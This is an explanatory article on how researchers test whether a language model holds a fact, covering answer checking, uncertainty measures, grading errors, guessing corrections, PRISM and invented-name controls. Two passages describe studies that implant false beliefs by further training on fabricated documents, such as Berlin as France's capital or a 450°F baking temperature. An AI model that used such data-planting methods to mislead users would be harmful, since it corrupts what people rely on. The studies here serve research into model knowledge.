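# Testing whether a language model holds a fact: answer checking and uncertainty quantification as evidence

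## What it means for a model to hold a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the program predicts each next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. A trained model will complete "The capital of France is" correctly without looking at a document. But nobody enters facts into the weights one at a time, and there is no index of them, so researchers have to test the model to find out which other facts it has learned.

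Two common tests are answer checking, which compares the model's reply with the known answer, and uncertainty quantification, which measures how certain the model's replies are without using the known answer. People readily report a good result on either as "the model knows this", so it matters what that phrase could mean. In most of this research, a fact is a statement that links a subject to an object by a relation. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France, capital, Paris.

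### Memory in the weights

The information in a model's answer can come from several sources. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric memory, which training has fixed in the weights, from contextual memory, which the model builds up from its input text, and external memory, such as documents that a search tool fetches. To examine parametric memory alone, researchers ask the question with no passage to read and no search. This is called the "closed-book" setting, by analogy with an exam.

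The precaution matters because a model can take an answer from its prompt (the text a user supplies). *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Barack Obama is the current US president. If the prompt includes a news item naming a later president, a right answer is evidence that the model can use the item, but not that its weights contain the news.

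Even in the closed-book setting a question does not have one answer filed against it, as it would in a database. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the steps:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

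*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as fitting a probability distribution to text, which implies a distribution over continuations of any plausible opening. Every possible answer to a question therefore has some probability, whether or not the training text contained anything useful, and the user sees one answer drawn or selected from that distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

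The reply also depends on how the program selects from the distribution. Suppose the right answer to a question is Boston, a single token with probability 0.4, while the token "San" has probability 0.5 and leads equally often to San Diego and San Jose. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, begins with "San" and ends on an answer with probability 0.25, although Boston was the most likely complete answer. Sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, would give Boston 40% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues cite this problem, along with the effect of different phrasings, as a reason to distrust any single reply as evidence of what a model knows. They instead define knowledge by how well the model ranks right answers above wrong ones.

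### Held, recalled, expressed

Someone who says that a model knows which band first played at the Boardwalk club in Manchester may be making any of three claims. The first is that the model holds the fact, meaning that its weights contain enough information to single out Oasis as the answer (some papers say that the model "encodes" it). The second is that the model can recall the fact, meaning that it answers an ordinary question correctly without outside help. The third and weakest is that the model expressed the fact on this occasion. A model can express a fact by chance even if its weights do not hold it, and it may fail to express one that they do hold.

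In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether 13 models held and could recall 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model held a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question placed at that point. The model had to succeed on only one of these two tasks. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis first played and who first played at the Boardwalk). The model had to succeed on all four. It succeeded on a task or question if more than half of its gradable replies, out of eight attempts, were correct.

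The two measures gave very different results. Strong models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, held 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since one success in two is an easier standard than four in four. But the stricter standard is useful because it can reveal that a model has a link in its weights and cannot always use it, as when the model can name the venue given the band but not the band given the venue. The percentages are for facts from Wikipedia, whose subjects are relatively prominent, and may well be lower for more obscure material.

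Similarly, a model may be able to recall an answer that it does not give by default. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) took questions that models got wrong under greedy decoding and sampled 128 answers to each. For some questions, the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for right answers to questions about other facts. After this training, the models correctly answered about 52 percent of the questions in that 9-to-16 range under greedy decoding. Since the training had not covered these facts, the most likely explanation is that it made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. Yang and colleagues treat the count out of 128 as a measure of how easily a model produces an answer, not as proof that its weights do or do not contain it.

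The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction in its definitions. Knowledge is within a model's parametric boundary if at least one possible phrasing of the question would get the model to answer correctly, and within the outward boundary if the model answers correctly on every phrasing that testers have tried. Testers always try only a small subset of the possible phrasings, so it is much easier to confirm that a model holds a fact than to rule it out.

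### Stored content and truth

Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, even when that text is wrong. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued the training of eight models on documents that included statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each country they targeted. They then gave each model the opening of a sentence about the capital and compared the probabilities it assigned to the true and false cities. Depending on the model, the false city had the higher probability in an average of 95.8 to 100 percent of these comparisons.

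Such a model has learned something about the capital of France, but it would be odd to say that it knows the capital is Berlin. Usage in the literature varies. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) counts whatever a model learned as parametric knowledge, which would include "Paris is the capital of Italy". Using two words is less confusing. A model *stores* content, whether true or false, and *holds* a fact only when the content it stores identifies the right answer.

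A model can also hold a falsehood deeply enough to use it in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents from a world in which cooks bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested it on tasks in which the temperature matters only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven. Falsehoods implanted this way often carried over into the model's work much as genuine knowledge does. Claims that contradict basic science held up less well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

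A model can be wrong about a fact without anyone planting a falsehood, because facts change after the training text is written. The survey of knowledge boundaries mentions that LLaMA2 tended to answer from material of around 2019, although its training text ran to 2022.

### Definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. The simplest starting point is true belief, where a model knows a statement *p* if *p* is true and the model believes it. Belief here means high confidence in *p* relative to rival answers, because a model assigns a fair probability to almost any grammatical sentence. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France gives Paris a higher probability than Lyon or Berlin.

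Each definition adds something to this or alters it, and they do not all treat a lucky guess alike.

| Definition | A model knows *p* when | A lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and whatever follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | excluded, because a guess is not a belief |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true and believed, and there is a rationale for it, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training text | excluded, because nothing justifies it |
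| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes it only as a result of aiming at the truth | excluded, because the success is accidental |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably has true beliefs about *p* and its relevant consequences | excluded only as far as the belief condition excludes it |
| Knowledge as basic | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | not excluded, if the bank is simply whatever the model outputs |

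The choice of definition can change the verdict on the same replies. Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur, and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, so on the strict true-belief definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On the predictive definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for most mammals. It also knows this on the justified-true-belief definition, because it could explain step by step why the platypus is a mammal. There is no professional consensus either. The researchers surveyed 105 volunteers, and 54 percent of the philosophers among them held that present language models do not have knowledge, compared with 31 percent of the computer scientists.

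All but the last of these definitions require both truth and belief, which is what matters for the two tests. Truth alone would include lucky guesses, since a model that spread its probability evenly over the calendar would still get a stranger's birthday right about once in 365 attempts. Confident errors, such as the Berlin answer, would count if confidence were sufficient. Requiring both truth and confidence excludes these cases and comes close to the simplest form of true belief, without requiring the consistency that the platypus answers lacked.

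A confident, correct answer can still be lucky. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man who is confident, for no reason, that a coin will land tails. It does, but few would say he knew it would. This is the usual argument for requiring justification, which neither a right answer nor a high probability can supply. Confidence also differs from belief, which many philosophers take to be something like a commitment, more than a fairly high estimate of probability. It is an open question whether a model's probabilities behave like degrees of belief at all. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which should have had no effect.

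Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Colin Radford, Albert correctly answers a quiz question about when Queen Elizabeth died, but thinks he is only guessing. He also gets many similar questions right, which suggests that he once learned these dates and has not forgotten them. If Albert knows the date, then low confidence does not prove ignorance in a person or a model. For some purposes, people check only whether the answer is correct, as when a teacher finds out how many students know the capital of Austria by counting the ones who write "Vienna".

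### The two tests and their uses

In answer checking, a researcher asks the model a question without giving it outside help, and a person, a string-comparison rule or a second model decides whether the reply matches a reference answer. Shaier and colleagues define known knowledge this way, as the questions a model answers correctly without context. Answer checking tests truth directly but shows little about belief, since the model may have assigned a correct reply high probability or may have sampled it by chance from many answers with similar probabilities.

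Uncertainty quantification estimates how certain a model is from its distribution over answers, without using a reference answer. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) lists three methods: asking the model to state its confidence, sampling many answers and measuring their agreement, or reading a signal from the model's internal states. Researchers can also work directly from token probabilities. They treat low uncertainty as a proxy for belief. They can measure it even for questions without a recorded answer, but a model would score as well if it were certain that France's capital is Berlin as if it were equally certain that it is Paris.

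Developers can use the tests to choose training data. To train a model to admit ignorance, they need to sort questions into those it can answer and those it cannot. R-Tuning, a method for this kind of training, used these two tests to sort them. A wrong label trains the model either to guess when it doesn't hold a fact or to claim ignorance of a fact it does hold.

The tests also help diagnose errors. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers a model gives because it lacks the right one from those it gives despite holding the right one, and finds the second kind common across models and datasets. Missing facts call for more training text or a larger model, according to Calderon and colleagues, whereas further training or letting the model reason before it answers may fix failures to recall facts it holds.

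The last use arises while a system is running, when an assistant connected to a search engine has to decide for each question whether to answer from its weights or look the matter up. Searching every time is slow and can bring in misleading pages, but never searching leaves the user with answers like the three birthdays. The assistant has no reference answer to check against, so it has to decide using some measure of certainty. This fails when the model is certain of something outdated, because the assistant then won't search.

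## How answer checking works, and what a correct answer shows

Answer checking has five steps. A researcher writes a question, decides how the model will generate its reply, collects one or more replies, grades them against a reference answer, and applies a rule to decide whether the grades are good enough. Each step leaves room for choice, so two researchers can test the same model on the same fact and reach opposite conclusions. Even a correct answer may not have come from the model's memory.

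### From the question to the grade

Researchers often start from a database of facts and use a template to turn each entry into a question. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used questions such as "Where is Paris located?", built from Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. They left out questions with more than one correct answer, because a model could give a correct answer other than the recorded one. Because some answers also go out of date, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, included a date in their questions about the world ("By Sep. 2025") and the software version in their questions about programming.

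A model that has only been pre-trained just continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore put four answered questions of the same kind before each question. For example, before asking what Ron Konopka's occupation is (he is a geneticist), they listed four other people with their occupations. The choice of examples affected the replies, so they repeated every question with ten different sets of examples.

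Greedy decoding gives one repeatable reply to each prompt. Researchers sample to see what else a model might answer, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. As the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Calderon and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Gekhman and colleagues at 0.5, so the numbers of correct replies in the two studies are not strictly comparable.

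The researcher also has to decide whether to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact, but it also lets the model infer the answer from other facts or make an educated guess. Calderon and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off whenever they tested what a model had stored.

Finally, a grader compares each reply with the reference answer. The simplest grader is exact match, a program that accepts only identical text.

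### How many correct replies are enough

If the researcher collects only one reply, the fact counts as known if that reply is correct. Several replies require a threshold, such as the "more than half" that Calderon and colleagues used. Feng and colleagues collected ten replies and counted a fact as known if the correct answer was the most frequent one.

Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts into four categories instead of just known and unknown. For each fact, they collected one greedy reply and sixteen sampled ones with each of the ten sets of examples, or 170 replies in total. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if all ten greedy replies are correct and "MaybeKnown" if only some are. It is "WeaklyKnown" if no greedy reply is correct but at least one sampled reply is, and "Unknown" if the right answer never appears. Researchers still use these categories, for example in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations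 and How to Fix It* (2026).

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, and samples ten replies. Four give the right answer, Punta Gorda. Belmopan and Belize City get two each, and Dangriga and San Ignacio one each. (The question comes from Gekhman and colleagues' data, but the counts are made up.) The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
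| One sampled reply | known, with a probability of 40 percent | the verdict depends on which reply the researcher happens to draw |
| More than half correct | not known | four out of ten is too few |
| Correct answer most frequent | known | four replies against two for the nearest rival |
| Four categories | at least WeaklyKnown | one correct reply rules out Unknown, and the greedy replies decide the rest |

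The choice of rule can change the overall result for a model just as much. Gekhman and colleagues sorted their questions for PaLM 2-S, a Google model of 2023, and found 24 percent HighlyKnown, 23 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 36 percent Unknown. The model would count as knowing 24 percent of the facts if the rule required ten correct greedy replies, but 64 percent if it required only one correct reply among 170.

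Chance also affects the result, because ten replies are a small sample. If a model has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly each time, six or more of its ten replies will be correct about one time in six. More replies make a majority rule more reliable but an "at least once" rule more lenient. A model with a 1 percent chance of answering correctly each time will do so at least once in ten samples about 10 percent of the time, and at least once in 160 samples about 80 percent of the time.

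The "most frequent" rule, as Feng and colleagues apply it, can class a fact as known even when most of the model's replies are wrong. They group all correct replies together, however worded, but group wrong replies only if the text is identical, and they count a tie as known. A model would therefore pass if it gave one right answer and nine different wrong ones, or if it gave the right answer four times and the same wrong answer six times in three different wordings. Such cases seem to be uncommon, since nearly all ten replies were correct for most of the facts classed as known.

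Gekhman and colleagues checked whether their rule sorts facts sensibly by briefly training the model further on a mixture of other questions, then testing it again with greedy decoding. It correctly answered 98 percent of the HighlyKnown questions, 68 percent of the MaybeKnown, 14 percent of the WeaklyKnown and 2 percent of the Unknown. The categories came out in the expected order, and few facts classed as Unknown were easy to elicit. When they classified facts with fewer than ten sets of examples, the model could answer more of those classed as Unknown, which supports varying the prompt as well as resampling. The low figure for WeaklyKnown suggests that one correct reply in 160 is poor evidence that the model can use a fact.

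### Mistakes by graders and in reference answers

Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some right ones. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 replies that had failed exact match and found that 90 were wrong. Six were paraphrases of the reference answer, and four were more specific or less specific than the reference. Repeating the question does not help, because a model that always uses the paraphrase will fail every time.

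A model used as a grader can recognise that Tim Keller and Timothy M. Keller are the same mayor of Albuquerque. It can also label awkward cases. Calderon and colleagues had their grader choose between correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but at a different level of detail) and other, which covered refusals and answers that the grader could not verify. They excluded partially correct and other replies from the calculation. In their comparison, graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2 percent of replies. This is reassuring but does not prove that the graders are accurate, since both may accept the same mistake.

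Comparison with human judgements is better evidence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test of question answering over a collection of 800 PDF documents, and measures the grader's errors on 200 replies that people had also judged. The grader accepted 98 percent of the replies that people considered correct (its sensitivity) and rejected all those that people considered wrong (its specificity). Knowing these two rates, a researcher can correct an overall score. If *t* is the true share of correct replies, the share *c* that the grader marks as correct consists of right answers it accepts and wrong answers it lets through:

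c = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives

t = (c + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With this grader, the correction changes a raw score of 50 percent to 51 percent. With a worse grader, such as one with 95 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the corrected score would be 47 percent. The correction applies to the score for a whole set of questions. It cannot identify which individual facts the grader got wrong, which someone sorting facts into known and unknown would need to know.

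The reference answer can also be wrong, in which case a model that holds the true fact will fail and a model that learned the same mistake will pass. Feng and colleagues had two models check their question-and-answer pairs, and on average the models judged 94.3 percent to be factual. If the rest are errors, about one pair in eighteen is unreliable. Reviewing the questions that nobody answers correctly can reveal such errors. For the PDF test, a review of the questions that no model or person had answered correctly led to replacing fewer than 1 percent of the reference answers and adding to fewer than 5 percent.

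A reference answer may also be true but not fit the question. CounterFact, a widely used collection of facts, contains the unfinished sentence "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", with "medicine" as the reference answer. A model that completes it with "medicine" gets a point for saying the opposite of the fact.

### Blind guesses

Even if the reference answer is right and the grader makes no mistakes, a model may get a correct answer by luck. This is easiest to see, and to correct for, in a multiple-choice test. Suppose each question has *m* options, the model holds a share *k* of the facts and always answers those correctly, and it picks at random on the rest. Its share of correct answers, *p*, is then

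p = k + (1 − k) / m

Multiplying by *m* gives mp = mk + 1 − k, and rearranging gives

k = (mp − 1) / (m − 1)

With four options and 70 percent correct, k = (2.8 − 1) / 3 = 0.6, so the model holds 60 percent of the facts and guessed a quarter of the remaining 40 percent correctly. This is the same correction as for an imperfect grader with a specificity of 1 − 1/*m*, because the model guesses correctly on one in *m* of the facts it does not hold.

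Asking repeatedly also helps rule out blind guessing, as long as the model guesses independently each time. With four options, a model that guesses at random has about a 2 percent chance of getting at least six of ten replies right.

The formula assumes that a model either holds a fact or guesses at random among all the options. But suppose a model holds none of the facts in a four-option test, and can always rule out two options because the names look wrong for the country in question. It will get 50 percent right by guessing between the other two, and the formula will estimate that it holds a third of the facts. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models picked the correct option 33 to 44 percent of the time on questions about events after their training data ended, whose answers they could not have memorised.

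The correction is even smaller for open questions. As the number of possible answers grows, *k* approaches *p*, so the formula subtracts almost nothing. That is reasonable for a birthday, which is hard to guess, but not for the country Astrid Lindgren was born in, which a model could guess from her Swedish-sounding name.

How much a correct answer shows therefore depends on how easily the model could have given it without the fact. Let *h* be the probability, before the test, that the model holds the fact, let *r* be its chance of answering correctly if it does, and let *g* be its chance of answering correctly if it does not. After one correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

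P(holds the fact | correct) = hr / (hr + (1 − h)g)

If h = 0.5 and r = 0.9, one correct answer about a birthday, where *g* is 1/365, raises the probability that the model holds the fact to more than 99 percent. One correct answer about a country that the model would guess correctly 80 percent of the time raises it only to 53 percent. Asking about the country again does not help much, because a guess based on someone's name will tend to be the same each time.

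### Educated guesses in early language models

Early research on facts in language models took little account of this. It often used BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in sentences, and a collection of facts called LAMA. Researchers gave BERT sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___" and counted how many it completed correctly.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the five most common answers to a typical LAMA relation accounted for 48 percent of its questions, so a model could do well by favouring big cities and large countries. They built a second collection with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a given relation appeared equally often. The five most common answers now covered only about 8 percent of the questions, but the five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52 percent of its replies. Its accuracy fell from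 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on the new collection.

They then removed the subject and asked BERT to complete "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, its answers without a subject correlated strongly (above 0.6) with its answers when the subject was included. Much of BERT's output depended on the phrase "was born in", and the person's name had only a moderate influence.

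This also explains an odd result about the wording of prompts. BERT correctly named where people had worked 11 percent of the time with the natural prompt "x used to work in y", but 40 percent of the time with "x was born in y", even though the second prompt is about birthplaces. That prompt happened to steer BERT towards the places that were common answers in LAMA. A researcher who searches for the highest-scoring prompt may therefore find the one that best fits the distribution of answers rather than the one that best draws out facts.

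Giving the model solved examples caused a similar problem. Cao and colleagues found that examples mainly taught BERT what type of thing to answer with, such as a city, and did not help it pick the right city. This is harmless if the examples are meant to get replies in the right format, but it raises the score.

BERT was much smaller than current models, and its 16.5 percent accuracy on the balanced collection is not negligible. The method is still useful because a sharp fall in accuracy when the common answers are no longer common shows that part of the model's original score came from guessing.

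### PRISM

Balancing the answers shows that a model is guessing on some questions, but not which ones. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to sort individual answers by how the model arrived at them. They applied their method, PRISM, to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and to two versions of Llama 2. PRISM uses three criteria.

The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all. The sentence has to contain a subject and a relation, and the next word has to be the right type, such as a place name rather than "the".

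To measure confidence, the researchers gave the model several paraphrases of each sentence and looked at its three most likely next words for each. An answer counted as confident if it was among the three for at least five paraphrases, and as unconfident if it appeared for only one.

The last criterion is whether the model could have relied on a superficial cue. The researchers looked for three kinds:

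- The answer repeats part of the subject, as when a model says that San Salcos is the capital of "Sal".
- The person's name suggests the answer. The researchers told the model that the name was common in a certain city or country and checked whether the answer was among its ten most likely completions.
- The wording suggests the answer. They replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and again checked the ten most likely completions.

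They also estimated whether the model was likely to have memorised the fact, based on how often the subject's Wikipedia page was viewed in 2019. They considered memorisation unlikely if the page had fewer than 1,000 views.

Together the criteria define four scenarios:

| Scenario | Completes a fact | Confident | Free of cues | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | no | not tested | not tested | "Benjamin later joined a number of": other |
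| Guesswork | yes | no | not tested | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio (in fact Philadelphia) |
| Heuristics recall | yes | yes | no | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of": Canada |
| Exact fact recall | yes | yes | yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |

To collect clear examples of answers based on cues, Saynova and colleagues used a name generator to invent people (such as Balo Windhair), towns, bands and companies, and checked that none had an exact match in Wikidata. The people included 1,000 with fantasy names and 200 each with German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names. A model can't have memorised a fact about someone invented for the experiment, so any confident answer must have another source. The experiment produced thousands of confident answers. For example, GPT-2 XL answered that Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan, and gave the same kind of answer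 across several paraphrases. Consistency across paraphrases is therefore not enough to show that an answer comes from memory.

Saynova and colleagues then examined 1,209 items from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Earlier studies had used these items to find out where the model stores facts, assuming that it was recalling them. The researchers found possible cues in 510 items: the wording in 335, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. Separately, they judged that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the items, because few people had viewed the subject's page. The two groups shared 172 items, so there was some reason to doubt that the model was recalling the fact in 703. About 478 items, or 40 percent, had a popular subject and no detectable cue, and may be genuine recall.

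These estimates could be wrong in either direction. A cue shows only that the model could have guessed. A model may well have memorised that someone with a Korean name is from Korea, and the filters would still flag the answer, particularly as they accept anything in the top ten. The filters also miss some cues. They found no explanation for 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects, though the source of some was obvious, as with the answer that Nina Schopenhauer works in philosophy. CounterFact has only one wording for each fact, so the researchers could not test for confidence, and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses.

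Other evidence from the same study supports the view that the wording alone gave away some of the answers. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject, which should make it much harder to recall a fact about that subject. But for 22 of the 1,209 items the correct answer became more likely, and for another 37 its probability fell by less than 40 percent. For example, a model doesn't need to know who a player is to complete "professionally plays the sport of ice" with "hockey".

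The four scenarios also look different inside the model. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject and then restores one internal state at a time to see which states bring the original answer back. For exact recall, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The other scenarios did not have this pattern. A small classifier trained on the traces identified the right scenario 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These models thus seem to arrive at an answer differently when they recall a fact than when they use a cue, although the boundary is not sharp.

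The count of 365 would be harder to defend for a newer model, because page views no longer reliably indicate which facts a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro held 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their test, nearly the same share as from the most-viewed fifth.

### Guessing in newer models

Larger models have memorised more, but they are also better at working out a plausible answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports how six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did on the PDF test when they saw only the questions, not the documents, and were told to guess if unsure. They got between 9.1 and 15.2 percent right, averaging 11.2 percent. The paper attributes about 3 percentage points of that average to chance and the other 8 to facts memorised in training.

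That division is less certain than it looks. The figure for chance is half of the *correct* answers to questions with two options, such as yes or no. Random guessing would get half of *all* such questions right, which is more, so the real contribution of chance may be higher. The study also counts every correct answer to other kinds of question as memorised. Some probably are, such as the answer that the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934. But GPT-5 also correctly expanded MOTCA, an Afghan ministry, as Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation. It may have read this somewhere, or it may have worked it out from the initials and the usual names of ministries, and the correct answer doesn't show which.

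### Invented subjects as a control

To separate memory from cues, a researcher needs to estimate how often the model would give the same answer without the fact (*g* in the formula above). One way is to ask the same question about a real person and a made-up person with a similar name, and grade both responses against the correct answer for the real person. If the model says "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren and equally often for invented women with Swedish names, its answer about Lindgren is no evidence that it holds the fact. If it says "Sweden" much more often for Lindgren, the difference must come from something it has learned about her.

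Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used a careful version of this design with 995 celebrities. Each celebrity had up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the real name by one small edit, and one unrelated name suited to the same region and gender. They excluded the names of other well-known people.

Their experiment involved labelling text rather than answering questions. They put each name into a short passage, such as one about joining a community choir, that gave no information about the person's work, age or country. They then asked three current models to label these attributes using only the passage, so the correct response was that the information was missing. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nevertheless supplied the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the famous name than for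 the unrelated one. For age and country, the differences were 14.9 and 6.8 points. The effect appeared only for celebrities the model recognised. Since the passages were otherwise identical, the extra accurate labels must have come from what the model had learned about the celebrities.

The experiment shows that the control can detect memory even when a model is supposed to ignore it. The 17 points do not estimate how many occupations the model holds, because it was told not to use outside knowledge, and in a separate test each of the three models recognised at least 93 percent of the celebrities.

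When Gekhman and colleagues decided against using made-up facts in their study, they pointed out that most facts a model lacks are about subjects it has encountered. It may have learned who Barack Obama is, for instance, but not where he was born. If a model has learned that a novelist wrote in Swedish and won Swedish prizes, it can guess the country of birth, but for an invented novelist it has only the name to guess from. A control that uses invented subjects will therefore underestimate how often the model could guess correctly, and make some guesses look like memory.

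It is safer to ask for something that related knowledge does not reveal, such as the novelist's exact date of birth instead of the country. Calderon and colleagues built their test this way, selecting only facts whose answers they judged a model could not guess from the preceding text.

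## What a wrong answer shows

A model that answers wrongly may lack the fact, or it may hold the fact and fail to produce it. The formula for a correct answer has a counterpart for a wrong one, with the same *h* (the prior probability that the model holds the fact), *r* and *g* (its chances of answering correctly with and without it):

P(holds the fact | wrong) = h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − g))

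Suppose h = 0.5 and the question asks for a birthday, so *g* is 1/365. If the model recalls 90 percent of the facts it holds, a wrong answer lowers the probability that it holds the birthday from 50 percent to 9 percent. If it recalls 60 percent, the probability falls only to 29 percent. A wrong answer is therefore good evidence that a model lacks a fact only if the model reliably recalls the facts it holds, and several studies suggest that models do not.

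### Right answers further down the list

One way to examine a wrong answer is to check which other answers the model gave a high probability. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the *k* most probable tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B scored 17.2 percent with *k* = 1, 57.9 percent with *k* = 5 and around 90 percent with *k* = 100.

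These figures are too generous to measure knowledge. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Man" would count for Manchester, though it could also begin Mandela or Manila. Among 100 tokens, some accidental matches are likely. Oddly, the scores can also fall as models grow. On questions about popular books, LLaMA3-8B scored 68 percent and the much larger LLaMA3-70B only 44 percent.

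In a second, more convincing experiment from the same study, Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for the reply "unsure", which the prompt had allowed, so the models had to name something. On questions about DBpedia's most common subjects, LLaMA3-70B's share of right answers rose from 11.2 to 23.0 percent. Some of the new right answers may be guesses. Still, neither an "unsure" reply nor a wrong answer shows that a model lacks the fact.

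### Knowledge as ranking

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compare complete answers instead of single tokens. They list plausible answers to a question, sort them into correct and incorrect, and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scoring method is any way of using the model to rate an answer. It ranks a pair rightly if it gives the correct answer the higher score. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs that the method ranks rightly:

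K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

If K is 1, every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to that method. A method that scored answers at random would give an average K of about one half. The full definition also averages K over all phrasings of the question, but the experiment used one phrasing per question to limit computation.

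K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens. Internal methods can also use its hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

The three external methods tested were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked. The internal method was a probe that estimated from the model's hidden states whether an answer was correct.

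The researchers gave Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each, asking whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one. For each question they collected one greedy reply and 1,000 sampled ones, and a larger model graded them. If the reference answer was not among the replies, as happened for 64 percent of the questions, they added it.

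The probe gave a higher K than the best external method for all three models on all four relations. The average relative gap was 40 percent (for example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.7). The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled replies were wrong. More surprisingly, for some of these questions (7.2 percent of the full set), the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent. Someone who only checked answers would class these facts as unknown, even after asking each question 1,000 times.

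Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. When the researchers let the probe choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2 percent under greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. It rose to 32.0 percent when they added the missing reference answers to the candidates, which nobody can do in practice.

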